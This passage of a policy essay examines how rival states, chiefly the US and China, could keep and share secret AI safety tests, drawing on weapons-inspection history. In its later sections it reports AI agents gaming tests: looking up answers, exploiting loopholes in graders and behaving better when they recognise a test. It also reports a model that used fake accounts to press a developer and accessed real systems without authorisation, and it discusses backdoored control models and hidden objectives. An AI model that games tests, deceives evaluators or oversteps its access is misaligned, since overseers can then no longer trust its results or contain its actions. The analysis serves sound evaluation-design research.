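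Most of the officials who described these operations were anonymous, and many details remain uncertain. The American government acknowledged giving UNSCOM intelligence support but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied allowing anything beyond the search for weapons. The distinction between searching for weapons and undermining the government was of little use to Iraq, because an intercepted call that helped an inspector find a document could also help an air force choose a target.

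By then the inspections had already ended. UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days, and Iraq did not let them back. The spying reports made it almost impossible to revive UNSCOM. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with a new body, UNMOVIC, but inspections did not resume until November 2002.

UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government, and UNMOVIC paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them information in return. These were improvements on UNSCOM. Iraq also cooperated more than it had in UNSCOM's last years, though probably mainly because American troops were massing nearby. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded anyway in March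 2003, so an independent body had again failed to persuade a powerful state that disliked its results.

### Who should staff a testing body

A body that tested AI models would face UNSCOM's problem in a worse form, because its inspectors might be working beside unreleased model weights.

The simplest lesson is that the body should employ its inspectors directly and accept intelligence without passing any on. No single state should supply and maintain the equipment either. The inspectors' host could examine a duplicate set, as the Soviet Union and the United States allowed in their 1990 nuclear protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state refuse particular inspectors in advance, but the state can't remove anyone from a team once it has been told of an inspection. A similar rule would reassure states that host AI tests, but a state with something to hide might use it to exclude the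 most capable inspectors.

Independent staff are not much help if a member can get their director removed. In April 2002 the United States, which paid over a fifth of the OPCW's budget, led a campaign to dismiss the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, and members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

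Many experts on cyberattacks work for governments, so a custodian will probably have to borrow some of them, and it should limit what any one expert knows. Suppose 20 experts write 100 questions each, and permanent staff secretly draw 400 of the 2,000 for a test. An expert who passes information to a government can reveal only his own 100 questions, of which about 20 will be in the test. Even if a developer trained on all 100, its score would rise by at most about 5 points. But if one state lent ten of the experts, it would know about half the test questions. The custodian should therefore cap each state's share of the writers and keep all of them from learning which questions the staff drew.

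### Models with planted properties

Rival states could use models with hidden skills to calibrate each other's evaluators, and a custodian could use the same models as control samples. It could give the evaluators the model under test along with two controls: a model that finds security flaws only after a particular phrase, and an ordinary model with no hidden skill. If the evaluators miss the planted skill, a clean result on the real model means little. If they report a hidden skill in the ordinary model, they might also accuse an honest developer. An evaluator who tossed a coin for each control would get both right a quarter of the time in one round, but only once in 64 times across three fresh rounds.

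Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that had graded its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams looked for the aim without knowing what it was, and three found it. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. An inspector with no more access than an ordinary customer might well fail a control of this kind.

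A chemist can make a control look exactly like the real sample, but disguising a model is harder. Models differ in style, speed and knowledge, and evaluators would soon notice if the control was much weaker than the model under test. The best disguise would be to plant the property in a copy of the tested model. This would require access to the weights, and if the developer planted the property, it would know which copy was the control and could make the property easy to find. One solution would be to run the custodian's training program on the weights inside a secure enclave.

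Controls could also help with disagreements like the one between Singapore and South Korea, whose systems gave the same model very different scores. The two countries' institutes could have run a simple scripted agent built to complete exactly half of the tasks. A system that scored it at 35% would have a fault in its set-up or marking. If both systems scored it correctly, the institutes could look for the cause in how the real model responded to their different tools. They would still need another way to decide which tools were the right ones to use.

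### Several laboratories, and questions that run out

To include another chemical laboratory, the OPCW only has to send one more vial of liquid, but each additional AI institute that receives a secret suite is another place where it can leak. The custodian could limit the damage by giving four institutes 100 different questions each instead of sending all 400 to everyone, but the institutes could then check each other's results only roughly. If the model refuses 95% of requests, two institutes' scores will often differ by several points by chance, and only a gap of more than about 6 points would suggest that something was wrong.

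The more important difference is that chemical samples stay useful after their contents are known. The OPCW publishes the hidden chemicals after each test, and it used thiodiglycol in both the 57th and 58th tests. Knowing that a chemical has been used before does not help a laboratory detect a few parts per million of it, and a laboratory that practises on every chemical the Convention covers gets better at its real job. The OPCW can even give the inspected state part of a real sample, whereas a custodian who gave a developer part of an AI test would reveal the questions in it.

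Chemical samples take work to make. Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* reports that the British laboratory that helped with the 56th test spent months checking the samples' quality. But once a recipe works, a laboratory can make another batch. If an AI custodian tested ten closed models a year with 400 single-use questions each, and each expert could write and check one good question a day, it would need about 18 full-time experts just to replace the questions. Governments could afford the salaries, but they might struggle to find 18 experts whom both sides trusted.

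AI models could write many of the questions, though the custodian would have to run the models on its own machines to keep the questions secret. For some subjects, it could also add a known flaw to ordinary software, as the chemists add a known chemical to hand sanitizer. New test programs would then be cheap to produce, and the custodian would know the right answers. But planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the scores could overstate how dangerous a model is.

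## Proposals for testing under a treaty

The OPCW has detailed rules about who may handle a chemical sample and when. Rival states have not negotiated similar rules for AI tests, but researchers have proposed several agreements on AI. The proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on tests and how much access to the models they would give a rival.

### Self-reports, inspectors and an "evaluations bot"

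Scher and Thiergart had an agreement between the United States and China in mind, and assumed that both governments would put serious effort into cheating. In November 2024 they estimated how feasible various methods of checking compliance were and how long each would take to develop. These are the ones most relevant to testing:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test their own models and report the results | High | Under 1 year |
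| Inspectors interview the people who build the models | High | Under 1 year |
| States protect whistleblowers who report violations | High | Under 1 year |
| Enclaves confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| An AI system does the testing and reports only the result | Medium | 1–4 years |
| States agree on how their models must behave, and verify it | Medium | 1–100 years (marked as uncertain) |

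Self-reporting is quick because it changes almost nothing, but Scher and Thiergart say it gives very little confidence on its own. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also says it can't replace outside verification.

A rival could check self-reported results by repeating some of the tests. Suppose a developer reports marks for 1,000 items and has falsified 50 of them. A verifier that repeats 60 items at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false mark. But it would also find mismatches in marks that were reported honestly, because a model's results can vary between attempts. In the Vancouver exercise, on more than half of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The developer would therefore have to record the random numbers the model used to choose its words, so that the verifier could reproduce each reply. Even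 then, small rounding differences between machines can change a word. Repeating tests also doesn't catch a model that the developer has trained to fail.

The verifier could repeat the tests in a data centre that both states trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart like this option for demanding tests because human experts could work closely with the model there, but they call such a facility "a tall order". Both states would also need to know that the developer had brought the right model.

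If neither state trusts the hardware, international inspectors could watch the developer's own staff run the tests. Elsewhere in the study, Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Even an inspector who can read the code may find it hard to tell whether the machine is running it.

One unusual proposal is an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two states would build together. The best tests may require retraining the model and experimenting on its weights, and neither state would want the other's experts to do that. The bot would have direct access to the weights but could report only a result that reveals no secrets. It could also write its own questions during the test, so nobody would need to hold a test suite.

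That would protect the questions less than it seems to. Each state would probably have a copy of the bot, and a developer could run the copy against its own model thousands of times to learn what the bot tends to ask. The tested model might also manipulate the bot, much as planted instructions misled agents in Vancouver. Scher and Thiergart say that such systems would need to resist jailbreaking better than the models of 2024 did. Someone would also have to supply the bot's underlying model, and China would worry about a hidden aim in an American one. In Anthropic's experiment with hidden objectives, only the teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, so China would want access to both.

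Scher and Thiergart also mention that a state could test its rival's model without cooperation by stealing it. The state could also look for signs, such as rapid automation, that the rival was using a much stronger model than the one it had submitted. They expect AI research and cyber operations, two of the uses that would worry the state most, to be hard to detect this way.

The chapter on evaluations treats the test questions as a secret the evaluator has to protect. It doesn't say who should write the questions, who should keep them between tests, or how two states should settle a dispute about one.

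### Proposals that rely less on tests

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme with two main parts. Two states would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres, and they would build another data centre, verified by both, for running computations on secret data. In principle, that data centre could run one state's secret test suite on the other's secret model weights. Lawfare explains the simpler case in which only one state has a secret. That state runs agreed code on its private data and proves to the other that the result is genuine.

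The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in March 2025, relies more on people. A developer whose training run exceeded an agreed amount of computing power would have to accept audits of its model, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause the developer's work if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would then be the natural choice to keep the tests. China does not belong to the existing network and would be very unlikely to let a group of American allies stop a Chinese laboratory's work. It would have to join first, probably with as much say as the United States.

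In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement, co-written by Scher, that does not rely on certifying models. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, along with research that could lead to superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Because compliance would not depend on test results, a developer could not cheat by training a model on stolen test answers.

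A limit on computing power has a different weakness, because computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of calculations, so a safe limit would have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart had described evaluations as a more direct measure of progress than computing power. They thought inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips immediately, but would find it difficult to verify that nobody was using them for a large training run. If a treaty used both tests and a computing limit, a test could show whether a model just below the limit was still too dangerous, and the limit would reduce the damage if the test missed something.

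Shih and colleagues, a group that includes American, Chinese and European researchers, divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. For a secret test, these could mean an inspector in the room, a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave the answers, and a chip that signs a record of what it ran. Shih and colleagues stress that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and discussion with governments and companies.

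### Four ways to keep the questions

An agreement that used secret tests would need to fill the gap in Scher and Thiergart's chapter. It could use one of the three forms of custody described at the start (each state uses its own suite, an international body holds one, or a joint team writes one). Alternatively, the two states could each write half of a suite and seal it before either half is used. These forms differ most in who can read the questions and what a state can do when its model fails.

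| Custody | Who can read the questions before the test | What a state can do if its model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each state tests the other with its own suite | The testing state | Ask its rival to reveal the questions |
| An international body holds the suite | The body's staff and some of its borrowed experts | Appeal to the body |
| A joint team writes the suite | Experts from both states | Ask its own experts whether the test was fair |
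| Each state seals half of the suite | Each state can read its own half | Compare the halves and open a sample of its rival's questions |

An international body makes the most sense when many states have models to test, because they can share the cost and outvote a state that rejects every result. With only two parties, the body adds another place where the test questions can leak.

A joint team would be the most likely to write questions that both states consider fair, but the states would have to isolate the team until the test was over. China isolates the people who write its national university entrance exam, but only for weeks. A team that wrote questions for ten models a year would either spend much of its working life in isolation or have to let some members go home knowing the questions for the next test.

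Having each state write and seal half of the test avoids most of these problems. Each side's experts work in their own country under their own security rules, and neither state has to show the other its questions in advance. However, each state knows half of the test its own model will take.

### A worked example with two sealed halves

Suppose the United States and China agree that no new model may find more than 20% of the flaws in a set of small programs. Each state writes half of the set, which is 500 programs with one flaw in each, and the marking rules. It attaches a long random number to every program, computes a hash of each program with its number, and combines the 500 hashes into one, which it publishes. The random numbers stop anyone from using the hash to check a guess at a program. If the state combines the hashes in a tree, it can later prove that any one program was in its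 half by revealing that program, its random number and about nine other hashes.

Both states publish their hashes before either has access to the other's new model, so neither can later replace its programs with ones chosen to make that model fail. A hash can show that a file has not changed, but not that the state has kept the file from its own laboratories.

The states then run all 1,000 programs on a new Chinese model, in an enclave or a data centre that both accept, and score the halves separately. The model finds 60 of the 500 Chinese flaws (12%) and 130 of the 500 American ones (26%). If the halves were equally difficult, chance would produce a gap of more than 5 points only about one time in 20. The 14-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

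The gap alone does not show that China cheated. China may have trained the model to overlook the 500 flaws it knew about, but the American flaws may also simply be easier to find. To tell these apart, the states can run the same programs on an American model of similar ability. Here are three possible results for that model:

| American model on the Chinese half | American model on the American half | Most likely explanation |
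|---|---|---|
| 13% | 27% | The American flaws are easier to find |
| 26% | 26% | The Chinese model has an unusual weakness on the Chinese half |
| 26% | 12% | Each model does unusually badly on its own country's half |

The last two results are suspicious, but they don't prove that anyone leaked the questions. Chinese experts may know that Chinese models are bad at a certain kind of flaw and fill their half with it. That would be gaming the test, but the developer would not have seen any of the programs. The states could also run the programs on several open-weight models from other countries, so that the result doesn't depend on one American model.

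Innocent familiarity is a less likely explanation here, because Chinese models that had seen more Chinese-style code in training should find more of the Chinese flaws, not fewer. In a refusal test, however, familiarity and cheating would both raise a Chinese model's score on the Chinese half. Suppose the model refuses 98% of 500 Chinese requests and 88% of 500 American ones. This gap is also too large to be chance, but it may only reflect a difference in the subjects the two halves cover. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports CAICT's finding that foreign safety tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values. Chinese developers presumably train their models with the Chinese tests in mind.

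A small gap would not prove that a developer was honest either. A developer that trained its model to do badly on every search for security flaws would get low scores on both halves without having seen any of the questions. A developer whose government had stolen the other half would also get low scores on both.

The states should require a model to pass both halves of the test, rather than average its two scores. With averaging, the Chinese model in the example would pass at 19%, just under the limit. A state that trained its model to find none of the flaws in its own half could pass with 40% on its rival's half, twice what the agreement allows. If the model has to pass both halves, a low score on the state's own half can't offset a high score on its rival's, but the state's own half still gives it some evidence if its rival's half is unfair.

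After the test, each state could also ask to see 25 of its rival's 500 programs, drawn at random. If 50 of the 500 were faulty, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. Revealing the sample would use up only 5% of the rival's half, as long as the remaining programs had stayed secret. If the test had run on the developer's own servers, the developer could already have seen every program, so the testing state would lose little by revealing them all.

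### Questions too dangerous to share

A state may want to keep test questions about weapons secret from its rival, or both states may want to keep them secret from everyone else.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a subject whose secrecy hinders joint testing. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even if the writer has never worked for the government. An American expert could not legally put such information in a question for a Chinese inspector, and China is unlikely to share its own design information more freely. A state could test its rival's model on this subject inside an enclave that releases only a score, but a single successful attack on the enclave could reveal weapon designs. I doubt that either government would take that risk to learn whether the other's model can provide information that the other's weapon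 designers already have. It may be better to leave secret nuclear material out of foreign tests and let each state test its own models on it.

In tests about biological weapons, the main worry is that the questions will leak to a third party. Both states have skilled biologists, who would learn less from a question about making a virus more infectious than a terrorist group would. The states therefore have a common interest in guarding such questions, although each would worry about whether its rival could keep them secure. They would also have to agree that neither may keep the model's replies, since a correct answer is usually more dangerous than the question.

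The rubrics need the same care as the questions. A question such as "How would you stabilise this sample for transport?" reveals little, but its rubric has to describe a correct answer. Custodians could store questions and rubrics separately, and let fewer people see the rubrics than check the questions.

The most dangerous item in a cyberattack test is an unknown flaw in software that people use, since anyone who sees it can exploit it until someone repairs it. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by planting flaws in test programs or using flaws that the software's makers have already repaired. Both countries already test models on cyberattacks. In 2025, CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found that non-experts could get working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China.

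Chemistry may be the easiest weapons subject to share, because both countries already accept the OPCW's tests. China has hosted a workshop with the OPCW on AI and chemical safety, and in a November 2025 white paper the Chinese government described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent.

Evaluators can also replace dangerous questions with safer ones about related skills. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which researchers led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It excludes the most sensitive material and covers closely related knowledge. Rivals could share a test like this without much worry. But it measures dangerous ability less directly, and a developer might remove the harmless knowledge from a model and leave the dangerous skill, or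 do the reverse.

Military models would probably stay outside any testing arrangement. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. If a laboratory adapts a certified civilian model for its country's armed forces, a rival country is unlikely to see the adapted model.

### What a tester learns about its rival

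Testing another state's AI models also produces intelligence about that state. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials say that safety talks with China are worthwhile partly because they show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can read this too, and it may make them less willing to let Americans test their models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access, verification, security and relative advantage among the concerns that could undermine the dialogue.

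The most useful things a tester learns may be a model's weaknesses. Suppose an American institute discovers a prompt that gets past a Chinese model's safeguards, and Chinese companies later use that model to handle their email. The institute could report the weakness so that the developer can repair it, but this would reveal part of the test. If it kept quiet, American intelligence could exploit the weakness. An agreement would have to specify whether the institute must report such weaknesses, and the tested state would find it hard to check compliance. Requiring reports is probably the better rule, even though the revealed questions could not be reused, because the agreement is supposed to make models safer.

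A tester could also train its own models on the replies. With 1,000 tasks, ten attempts at each and 5,000 words per attempt, a test of agents would produce 50 million words of the rival model's best output. That is far more than a developer needs to train new behaviors into a smaller model. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft are already a source of tension between the two countries, so American companies would be especially wary of this.

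An agreement can limit the damage by having the enclave or the bot report only a pass or a fail for each subject, so that the tester learns little it could copy. But the tester could not then investigate a surprising result, and the institutes found the misnamed file and the other faulty tasks in Vancouver by investigating such results. A full record that the two sides can decrypt only together would be a reasonable compromise here too.

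### Shared methods or separate tests

Some researchers think rivals can safely start by cooperating on testing methods. Bucknall and colleagues consider common protocols more promising for cooperation than the evaluations themselves. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder this.

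Much of this information is already public. Chinese evaluators can read the NAAIMES guidance on automated tests, and American evaluators can read Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports. Rules about repeating attempts, checking judge models and recording settings help each state test its own models and seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Elicitation techniques are more sensitive to share, because a better way of bringing out a model's abilities can also lead to a better product. Two states could therefore agree on how to report elicitation without exchanging their best techniques.

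The alternative is parallel national testing, in which each government tests its own companies' models and may share the results with the other. This protects secrets best, because no foreigner sees the weights or the questions, and neither state has to wait for the other. It also fits current practice, since CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers and CAICT does much the same in China.

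Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States might not need an international agreement if export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead. It could then control the most advanced models through its own laws. In 2026 the United States does not seem to have kept such a lead, since in American and British tests the best Chinese models were only months behind, and Chinese developers often publish their models' weights.

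Parallel testing also gives each government a reason to be lenient. If strict tests delayed American models while lax ones let Chinese models through, American companies would ask for laxer tests. Scher and Thiergart's assessment of self-reports would roughly apply to results from abroad as well, unless each state let the other repeat a sample of its tests.

The two approaches can be combined with little risk. The United States and China could begin by testing the same open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, using a test suite with two sealed halves, one from each country. Neither would have to reveal secret weights, and each could run the other's questions once the hashes were public. If the results disagreed, they could look for the cause before any release depended on the tests. This rehearsal would cost much less than the two nuclear explosions of 1988, but it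 would leave out the hardest part, testing a model whose weights are secret.

### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The two governments have not yet publicly discussed custody. Their current talks stem from a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not immediately issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a briefing by China's commerce ministry, reported that the first exchange on AI took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States.

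A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear what kinds of incident the channel would cover.

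American officials have come closest to mentioning tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, human authority over important decisions, and warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Checks before release would not have to involve foreign testers, since each state could check its own companies' models.

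In October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account with links to China's state broadcaster, described more fully what the Chinese side wanted. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it cited people involved in the negotiations and expected work on three subjects: a common way to classify and grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in broader exchanges that would include more countries. Joint testing was not on the list, but it would require a shared definition of a "major risk", because the two states could not agree on a pass mark without first agreeing on what is dangerous.

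It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. On 11 November, Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that Bessent said the United States had started on a new round of dialogue with China. He may have meant preparations, because six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming and said that the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that the round had happened, though officials may have met without saying so.

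The most relevant Chinese proposal for shared testing came a year earlier from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference. China's internet regulator, which is also its main AI regulator, organises the conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the committee's report, with contributions from about 40 experts in China and abroad. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the Safe AI Forum paper with Shih and others.

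According to AI Safety in China, the report objects that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety tests of advanced models. It proposes a system centred on the United Nations, with shared evaluation tools and testing platforms that would help warn countries of dangerous models. In an emergency, states could suspend risky experiments and stop companies from deploying a model.

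This is closer to an international custodian than anything the two governments have announced. But a shared platform could also be just common software, like the British testing software that CAISI already uses, with each state keeping its own questions. Political support is also uncertain. Official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. AI Safety in China takes this as a sign that experts are driving the idea more than China's leaders are.

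## What a pass on a secret test can prove

If two states have agreed who holds the test questions and nobody has leaked them, a new model can't pass by remembering those particular questions from training. But it may find the answers during the test, which secrecy makes less likely. It may also satisfy the marking program without doing the task, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and secrecy does little to prevent either.

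### Answers found during the test

An agent that can reach the internet may look up an answer during a test, even when the test is newer than the model and so can't have been in its training data.

CAISI published a review of its own test records in November 2025. It built a tool that used a language model to search the records for cheating, and people then checked each case where the cheating succeeded. Cybench's 40 tasks come from past hacking competitions, and some competitors have posted their solutions online. GPT-5 used such posts to solve Cybench tasks three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model had one attempt at each of 498 tasks, o3 twice found a newer version of the software that already contained the fix it was supposed to write. CAISI found no other model that succeeded in either way, though it warns that the tool may have missed some cases.

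Two of 498 tasks are worth only 0.4 percentage points. The effect on Cybench could be larger, since each task is worth 2.5 points if a model gets one attempt. The two models that looked up answers were among the most capable in the review, so better agents may do it more often. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task without solving it, and none guessed right.

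A secret suite would have stopped GPT-5 from finding solutions online, because nobody can post solutions to tasks they have never seen. It would not have stopped o3 from getting the newer software, which is on the web whether or not anyone knows it is part of a test. Disconnecting the agents from the internet would stop both. CAISI had left the connection open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software they needed, but a custodian could put that software on the test machine beforehand. The custodian still has to check the machine for answers, because CAISI found that agents had got the answer to one Cybench task from a settings file they could open.

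Some tests require web access, such as BrowseComp, a public OpenAI test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection system found 11 unintended solutions in a run where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a single-agent run, Anthropic marked three such solutions as wrong, and that score also fell by 0.24 points. Keeping the questions secret would keep the answer key off the web, but an agent could still notice that it was taking a test.

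### Passing without doing the task

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can attack a server through a known flaw in its software. A program monitors the server and records a success when it detects a particular effect, such as the server going down. CAISI uses its own version with 15 tasks, some of them private. Several models, including Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o, produced the required effect without using the flaw. Some tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

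Secrecy does not prevent this, because the agents could find an easier way to satisfy the program without having seen a task before. The same thing happened on SWE-bench Verified, where o4-mini passed the automatic checks on five tasks with repairs that would not have worked in real use.

Secrecy may make loopholes in a test last longer. CVE-Bench's developers have closed several and published a description of the changes that other testers can use. A custodian with a secret suite has to find the loopholes alone, and the surest way is probably to have people read the full record of every success that matters.

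A loophole in a test can hurt either party to an agreement. On a test of dangerous skills, where a low score is a pass, it adds successes that the model did not earn, and the tested state would rightly demand to see the record. On a refusal test, it adds undeserved passes, for example if a judge model passes a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the help anyway.

### Models that recognise a test

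Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can do this without having seen the questions, because test questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, with an obvious right answer or an obvious temptation, unlike most requests from real users.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with a score of 0.83. Given one random test transcript and one random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Some of the tests were well-known public ones, so memory may have helped the models. Both people and models did better on transcripts of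 agents than on ordinary conversations, which is a problem for tests of agents.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evidence in 2025 that some models do. They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

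The most recent figures come from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In each audit, an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

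That doesn't mean Mythos 5.2 would have behaved badly in the other 57%, or in real use. The awareness may have changed a choice for the better, for the worse or in a way unrelated to safety. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without that estimate, an inspector knows that the test affected the measurement but not how to correct for it.

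### What 1,000 clean answers show

Even a model that recognises nothing can pass by luck. If it fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it gets through n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 clean answers, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. That may be acceptable for rude replies, but not for help with a biological weapon. The earlier pass mark of 95 refusals out of 100 is much weaker, because a model that fails 5 of 100 could plausibly have a true failure rate of about 10%.

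The bound shrinks slowly as questions are added. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, the custodian would need about three million answers without a failure. Eighteen experts who together wrote 4,000 questions a year would take 750 years to produce that many. AI models could write the questions faster, but many would resemble one another, and the formula applies only to independent questions. If 1,000 questions are really 20 questions in 50 wordings each, and the model treats all 50 wordings alike, the bound is close to 14%.

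The items also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests come in a form the suite leaves out, such as instructions spread over a week of conversation, and the model fails on half of them. The model could get a perfect score on the test and still fail 5,000 times in a million requests, more than the bound appears to allow.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test weakens the bound further. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of the items and never fails on those, but always takes real requests for real. Only the other n(1 − a) items then measure its real behaviour, and the bound becomes roughly

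3/[n(1 − a)].

If the model recognised 43% of 1,000 items, the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.5%, which could be acceptable under an agreement. If it recognised 99%, only the other ten items would count, and the bound would be 26%. If it recognised all of them, the test would provide no evidence about the model's behaviour in real use, and adding more questions would not help much. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the share of items a model recognises.

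### Different goals, same answers

There is a more general argument that no test of behaviour, secret or not, can show what a model is trying to do. One model might refuse to help attackers because it is trying to prevent harm, another because it is trying to do well on tests, and a third because it is trying to get released so that it can pursue some other aim later. If the second and third can recognise when refusing serves their purpose, all three will give the same answers.

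Training has the same problem, because it rewards the answers and therefore rewards all three models equally. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that developers report results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

Passing a long secret test is strong evidence that a model is not just trying to pass if such a model would slip often, but weak evidence if it would slip rarely, and no evidence if it would never slip. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is only trying to pass, and the model then gives 1,000 clean answers. If such a model would slip on 1% of the questions, the result reduces that chance to about one in 200,000. If it would slip on only one question in 10,000, the chance falls only to 9.1%.

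A state needs to know a model's goal as well as how it behaves on a test, because the goal determines what the model does in situations the test did not cover, including those where it believes that nobody is checking. Knowing its behavior on the test would be enough if the model behaved the same way everywhere.

A dispute between UK AISI and Anthropic shows how this can happen. In a cyberattack test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the company disagree about whether this improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The two are on good terms and have studied the same kind of evidence, so it is hard to see how rival states could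 settle such a question from scores.

### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct way to stop a model from recognising tests is to take the test items from real use. An evaluator could remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model being tested write its own. The prompt would then contain the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details that test writers leave out.

Testing a model on records of real conversations works for common requests but not for rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 involved an attack on critical infrastructure, the evaluator would have to search about ten million conversations to find 100 examples. Governments would also have to let a rival state read their citizens' conversations, and few would agree. Old records are less useful for testing agents, since a new model may take a different step from the old one, and the record doesn't show how the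 real system would have responded to that step.

Connecting an agent to real systems solves that problem but creates a worse one, because the agent's actions can then affect real people and organisations. Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code approved happened during a test in which UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, its normal practice for cyber tests at the time. The model was asked to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI no longer leaves the connection on by default.

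Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a test told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A model that behaves well when it suspects its conduct is being tested may be less careful when it thinks the target isn't real.

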